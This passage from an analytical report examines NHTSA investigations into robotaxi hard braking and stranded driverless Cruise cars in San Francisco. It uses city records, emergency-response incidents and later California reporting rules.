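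The San Francisco crash matches the first cause in Cruise's recall, a wrong prediction about someone close behind. The Las Vegas crash is closer to the third cause, since the car was reacting to someone other than the motorcyclist who hit it. Zoox did not describe anything like Cruise's loss of sensor precision. Two companies with their own software made much the same mistakes, which suggests that the problem was not limited to Cruise's code. An ADS that brakes readily when it predicts a collision will sometimes brake for one that would not have happened, and a fast motorcycle changing direction at close range is hard to predict.

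Like Cruise, Zoox disputed that it had a defect. It cited the low severity of the crashes and the small chance of encountering such situations, and said that neither problem had recurred after 28 April 2024. It filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position". The recall covered 258 vehicles whose software Zoox had already updated.

When NHTSA closed the Zoox case on 31 March 2025, it had linked the company's hard braking to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. One of the four did not meet the Standing General Order's reporting criteria. Crash reports also exclude injuries to people inside a car that brakes hard but is not hit. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, TechCrunch found such injuries in workplace safety records from 2024 and 2025. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported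 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking, and one driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days.

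## What emergency calls and city records showed about stranded cars

PE22-014 also covered driverless Cruise cars that stopped in the road and stayed there, which NHTSA calls immobilization. Companies do not have to report a stop unless it contributes to a collision, so NHTSA had no official count and wrote when it opened the case that the number of incidents was unknown. It said it had learned of them from Cruise, news reports and two San Francisco transportation agencies. Much of the public evidence comes from those agencies' records, which began with 911 calls about robotaxis in the callers' way.

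### How a driverless car blocks a road

Cruise designed its cars to stop when they could not continue safely because of a fault, such as a flat tire, or because the ADS could not determine how to proceed. The car turned on its hazard lights and entered a minimal risk condition, the stopped state that an ADS falls back to. It was meant to pull over first, but it often stopped in a traffic lane. Cruise's remote assistance staff could then try to get it moving by advising the ADS. If they failed, a crew went out and moved the car by hand, which Cruise called a vehicle retrieval event.

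A car could also block a road without entering a minimal risk condition, at least as Cruise defined it. San Francisco's comments to NHTSA describe an apparent example, in which two Cruise cars held up traffic at construction cones on 5 August 2023 (City and County of San Francisco, 2023). A count of minimal risk conditions therefore leaves out cars that only hesitated for a long time, while every car that remote staff got moving is missing from a count of retrievals.

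In September 2022, city officials wrote, citing Cruise, that only field staff could move a car out of a minimal risk condition, according to CBS News (2022). By August 2023, the officials knew that only some stops required field staff.

### The outages of May and June 2022

A lost connection can disable many cars at once and keep staff from helping them. On the evening of 18 May 2022, Cruise lost touch with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents described in Wired's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff could not see where the cars were, talk to riders or use the system for moving stopped cars to the side of the road. Wired reported that the cars sat stopped in the street, but a Cruise spokesperson said they were able to pull over by themselves. Neither account gives the cars' positions, which would show which version is correct.

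On 28 June, less than a week after Cruise began charging fares, nearly 60 cars across the city stopped working over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a Cruise server. The largest known group blocked Gough Street, a major one-way road, near Fulton Street. According to Transport Topics' *Cruise Faces Scrutiny After Snafus*, Cruise said the connection between the cars and remote assistance kept dropping, so it called the cars back to the depot. Ten or 12 of them took the same route and ended up at the same intersection. Cruise's response to the connection fault therefore seems to have put so many cars in one place.

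Counts of the cars on Gough Street range from "more than a half dozen", in a TechCrunch report repeated by SFist (2022), to 20, from an eyewitness who spoke to the *San Francisco Examiner*, according to Silicon Republic. The city's count of 13 is the best figure because it is close to Cruise's own and NHTSA later used it when questioning the company. The counts may differ because only some include cars queuing around the corner. The figure of nearly 60 covers the whole city, including blockages elsewhere. Near Golden Gate Park that night, Cruise cars boxed in a driver named Calvin Hu, who drove over the median to escape and estimated that the blockage lasted at least 15 minutes.

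Clearing Gough Street took about two hours. The first Cruise worker arrived after around 20 minutes and put out warning triangles, according to a Reddit post cited by The Drive, and five or six more followed to move the cars by hand.

In May 2022 an anonymous Cruise employee wrote to the CPUC, alleging that the company lost contact with its driverless cars "with regularity". The employee said the cars blocked traffic, could hinder emergency vehicles and sometimes had to be towed. Wired reviewed the letter, but nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote it or how often contact failed. The May and June outages fit the allegation, but two outages are too few to show that such failures were regular. The CPUC would not say whether it had considered the letter before approving Cruise's permit on 2 June.

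California's DMV requires companies that operate driverless cars to certify that they have a two-way communication link with each vehicle and its passengers. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Wired that losing the link, as Cruise had during the outages, might violate the company's permit. The DMV said it would meet with Cruise to gather more information.

### What the city counted

San Francisco gave NHTSA its records through a different proceeding. In February 2022, GM and Cruise had asked the agency to exempt the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals, from some federal safety standards. NHTSA invited public comments, and in September the city submitted 36 pages, largely about Cruise's existing cars. The city pointed out that if an Origin stopped in traffic, a crew could not get in and drive it away.

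The city and Cruise published several counts over the next year, and they measure different things.

| Count | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Emergency calls from 28 May to 5 September 2022 | 28 calls about Cruise cars, plus 20 incidents found on social media |
| 92 | 29 May to 31 December 2022 | Unplanned stops in traffic lanes reported to the city, mostly by Cruise cars but some by Waymo's |
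| Almost 600 | June 2022 to June 2023 | Stops and driving errors by Cruise and Waymo cars |
| 431 | April 2022 to 16 August 2023 | Stops and driving errors by driverless Cruise cars, reported by the public and city employees |
| 177 | 1 January to 18 July 2023 | Cruise's own count of unexpected stops that needed a retrieval crew |

The count of 92 comes from *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), in which the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) opposed Cruise's plan to expand its paid service. SFMTA runs the Muni buses and trains. It found that 88% of the incidents happened on streets with Muni service and 19% in intersections. In 15% of reported cases, several Cruise cars were stopped together. Most of the stops were therefore in places where they could delay a bus or train. However, the agency did not say how much of Cruise's driving took place on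 Muni streets, so the 88% does not show that the cars were more likely to stop there than elsewhere.

All the city's counts are probably too low. An incident entered the records only if someone saw it and reported it, and Cruise's paid service ran at night, when few people were out. Many of the city employees who saw the most incidents, such as police officers, parking control officers and school crossing guards, could not stop work to write reports.

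The counts of 48, 92 and 431 cannot establish that the failure rate was rising rapidly. The 431 incidents include cars that failed to yield or drove into work zones, which the first two counts were not meant to capture. The city had also begun collecting reports from its own staff, and news coverage may have encouraged more people to complain. Most importantly, Cruise was driving far more miles by 2023, so the number of stops could have risen even if the cars had become somewhat more reliable. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of miles those cars drove in the same months, and Cruise kept much of that information confidential.

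Cruise counted 177 retrievals over 199 days, nearly one a day, and this count doesn't depend on witnesses. Cruise gave the average retrieval time as 14 minutes, but the city noted that the company had not said when it started timing. If it started only once it had decided to send a crew, other drivers were stuck for longer than 14 minutes on average.

### Fire crews and transit riders

On 26 July 2023 a Cruise car drove into a fire scene near 18th Avenue and Balboa Street, and remote staff did not direct it out for 30 minutes. A human driver could have moved when a firefighter waved. Most firefighters do not carry phones on calls, so with a driverless car they had to speak to a remote adviser through the car's window or pass a message through the city's emergency radio system. The adviser might then need several exchanges with the automated driving system before it moved the car. According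 to the city, a dispatcher called Cruise four times in six minutes in August 2022 and nobody answered.

Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the CPUC that, by 7 August 2023, fire department staff had filed 55 written reports of interference by driverless cars from Cruise and Waymo. The City and County of San Francisco's *Application of San Francisco for Rehearing of Resolution TL-19145* (2023) describes cars that blocked fire stations, forced fire engines to take another route or came close to crews and hoses. Nicholson said a fire can double in size in a minute. The reports are good evidence that cars got in the way, but they do not by themselves show that a fire spread further or a patient fared worse.

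Some of these incidents involved a moving car that had failed to recognize an emergency. On 12 June 2022 a Cruise car drove over a fire hose in use. Driving over a full hose can burst it and cut off the water, and an empty hose can catch in a wheel and sweep firefighters off their feet. In January 2023 firefighters had to break a Cruise car's front window to stop it from driving over their hoses. In such cases the danger came from a car that did not stop soon enough, so fewer stops would not necessarily have meant less trouble for the fire department.

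The clearest case of stranded cars delaying transit began at 9:07 p.m. on 23 September 2022, when five Cruise cars stopped on Mission Street near 29th Street. Two were in the bus lane, two were in the lane beside it and one was across the center line. A Muni bus with 45 riders could not get around them and lost at least 13 minutes. SFMTA estimated from normal ridership that the affected transit vehicles would have carried about 100 riders in the daytime, and that a stop at peak hours could have affected about 6,000 riders along the lines. The cars stopped almost an hour before Cruise's permitted hours for paid rides began. SFMTA complained that it could not tell which permit a stopped car was operating under.

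### The North Beach stoppage

Cruise told NHTSA in March 2023 that it had made technical and operational changes after Gough Street and had seen no cluster of similar size since. City records list two events in May 2023 with at least eight cars each. On the night of 11 August, ten Cruise cars stopped in North Beach, a neighborhood with narrow streets. The CPUC had voted the day before to let Cruise charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

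Cruise first blamed "bandwidth constraints" caused by a music festival in Golden Gate Park, more than four miles away. On 16 August it said instead that a pedestrian had deliberately touched one of the cars, which responded as if it had been in a crash and entered a minimal risk condition. Cruise said the festival's effect on bandwidth had caused a separate series of stops as people left the park. City officials doubted that one touch could explain backups on two different streets, and they were still trying to arrange a discussion with Cruise when they wrote to NHTSA the next day.

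If the network was overloaded, the cars failed at a large public event that Cruise could have planned for. If a pedestrian's touch was enough to stop a car, anyone could immobilize one and perhaps trap the cars behind it. Cruise had told NHTSA that the Origin would carry SIM cards from three phone carriers and could drive without a connection for a time, unless it needed remote assistance or customer support. But a car is more likely to need help on a crowded street, when the network is also busiest.

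### Was stopping the safe choice?

Cruise maintained that a car unsure of what to do should stop. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said in December 2022 that the cars were designed to be conservative, that such stoppages were rare and that none had caused a crash, according to CBS News. Chief executive Kyle Vogt later dismissed the disruption as "a 15-minute traffic delay" compared with a large public benefit.

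SFMTA replied that stopping to avoid a crash is not safe performance if the car's own driving created the danger. City officials also objected that Cruise considered only the risk of a collision. A stop may prevent a minor crash but delay an ambulance or make other drivers swerve into a bike lane, and it may endanger people who are nowhere near the car.

Cruise and the city disagreed, for example, about a stop on 19th Avenue that a television crew filmed for a report broadcast on 8 August 2023. A Cruise car with a reporter on board stopped diagonally across two lanes for 20 minutes. Cruise said the car had met an "unexpected construction zone" that would have required several lane changes, and that stopping was better than proceeding. The city replied that the construction had begun in late 2020, on a road that carries more than 100,000 vehicles a day.

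Both sides were partly right. Once the car could not navigate the roadworks, stopping may well have been safer than continuing. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian because it tried to pull over when it should have stayed still. But the roadworks were almost three years old, and the car should have been able to handle them. Stopping can be the best option available and still be evidence of poor driving beforehand. How safe a stop is also depends on how soon someone can move the car.

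### NHTSA's finding on immobilization

When NHTSA opened PE22-014, it said it would assess how often cars became immobilized, for how long, and how this affected safety. But in the data request described earlier, NHTSA asked Cruise for monthly counts of hard braking and not of immobilizations. On immobilizations, it asked only how Cruise had designed the system's fallback and minimal risk conditions.

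NHTSA asked Cruise more pointed questions about the Origin petition in January 2023 (date from Fortune, 2023). The agency asked when a car would stop in its lane instead of pulling over, when Cruise would send a crew, and what would prevent another incident like the one on Gough Street, according to Roads & Bridges' *The NHTSA is Seeking Answers from Cruise on Traffic Disruptions* (2023). It also requested records of every minimal risk condition in 2022. Cruise replied that it did not keep data for long on stops that ended without a retrieval, and it supplied only about six weeks of records.

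NHTSA evidently obtained some data on immobilizations, because it reported an analysis of them when it closed the case in August 2024. It concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the car had stopped and whether others could see it, and that the automatic hazard lights helped make it visible. None of the incidents NHTSA reviewed had led to a crash or injury.

This supports Cruise's claim that its stranded cars had not caused crashes, but NHTSA did not say how many incidents it had reviewed. If it had reviewed 177, the number of retrievals Cruise reported for the first half of 2023, and found no crashes, the true rate could still be as high as 1.7%, or about one crash in 60 stops. NHTSA also published no figures on how often cars stopped or for how long, although it had set out to assess both. Its closing summary does not mention delays to emergency vehicles, which it had listed as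 a risk at the start. If a late ambulance harmed a patient, a robotaxi company's records would probably not list that as an injury caused by a stopped car.

The remedy in the papers NHTSA published for Recall 24E-067 addressed only braking, so the recall did not cover stranding. Cruise therefore never had to identify a defect that caused the stoppages or show NHTSA a remedy for them.

### Later stoppages and California's rules

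Stranded robotaxis remained a problem after Cruise's service ended. In a letter of 18 December 2025 to the California DMV, SFMTA (2025) described a recent incident in which firefighters reached an overturned vehicle with injured people inside and found as many as five or six automated cars stopped nearby. The crew could not tell whether the cars would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and the patients. The agency also reported waits of up to 90 minutes for companies' field staff. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The city had asked NHTSA in August 2023 to investigate how robotaxis would cope with this kind of failure.

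SFMTA was commenting on draft DMV rules that would require companies to report when a car becomes immobilized, including whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. These reports would provide information that NHTSA had lacked, which had left it relying on news reports and the city's complaint records. A separate state law, due to take effect on 1 July 2026, gives companies 30 seconds to connect emergency responders with a remote worker who understands the car's situation and can affect its movement.

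SFMTA welcomed the reporting requirement but found weaknesses in the draft rules. Companies would self-certify that they met the 30-second standard without regularly reporting their response times, and the rules set no deadline for a crew to reach a stranded car. The agency also warned that the definition of immobilization might exclude a car still waiting for an answer to its request for remote assistance. Under that reading, a company could leave a car in traffic for half an hour without having to report it.
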